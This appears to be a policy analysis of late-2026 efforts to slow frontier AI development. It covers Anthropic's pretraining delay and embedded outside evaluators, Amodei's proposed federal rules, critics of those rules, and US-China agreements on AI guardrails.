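Embedded evaluators could still make the later steps possible, because companies won't keep to a shared limit if they can't tell whether their rivals are cheating. Six METR researchers have been embedded at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says neither company has given its evaluators everything an employee would get, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

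In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), David Karpf objects to letting the companies set the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, so he wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. His point applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a plan that depends on one executive's character lasts only as long as he keeps his job. Amodei's reason for starting with voluntary standards, quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly.

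On November 30, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had slowed some of its own work, though smaller research projects continued. The company delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would extend the delay if its safeguards weren't ready.

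The company is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Safety researchers can use the model during that time. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by two months. If the delay is proportional to the length of the wait, a 14-day wait at every company would delay full automation by about 11 days, and a wait at Anthropic alone would delay it by less.

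Even so, these measures are some evidence against the claim that a leading company can't afford to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the delay to be too short to matter. A more important test will come if the safeguards aren't ready in January and a rival has pulled ahead.

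### What governments have done

Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown. Later that month, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The companies signed it voluntarily, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards independent evaluation across the industry, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

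In his November essay, he asks Congress to go much further. Besides the waiting period and the embedded evaluators, he wants companies to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally, and before they release it. The government or approved outsiders would test the models, and officials could stop a model's training or use if it was too dangerous or its safeguards didn't match its capabilities. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

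Critics quoted by Common Dreams think this is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in it would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause has a clear end condition, but the ban makes no allowance for people learning to build superintelligence safely.

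Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported is an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Anthropic could answer him by supporting a bill that includes Amodei's five principles. Such a bill may have a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Punto Informatico notes that Trump could veto it.

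The United States and China have moved from refusing to slow down to discussing shared dangers. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

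Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This could make an accidental war less likely, but both countries can keep the agreement while building more powerful systems as fast as they like.

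The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when talks on them would begin. The announcement is still a change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails. To test whether they could manage a pause, the two governments could start by letting each other's inspectors confirm that one large data center in each country had stopped training for a week. That would cost little and show whether they could check a longer pause before either side had to rely on one.
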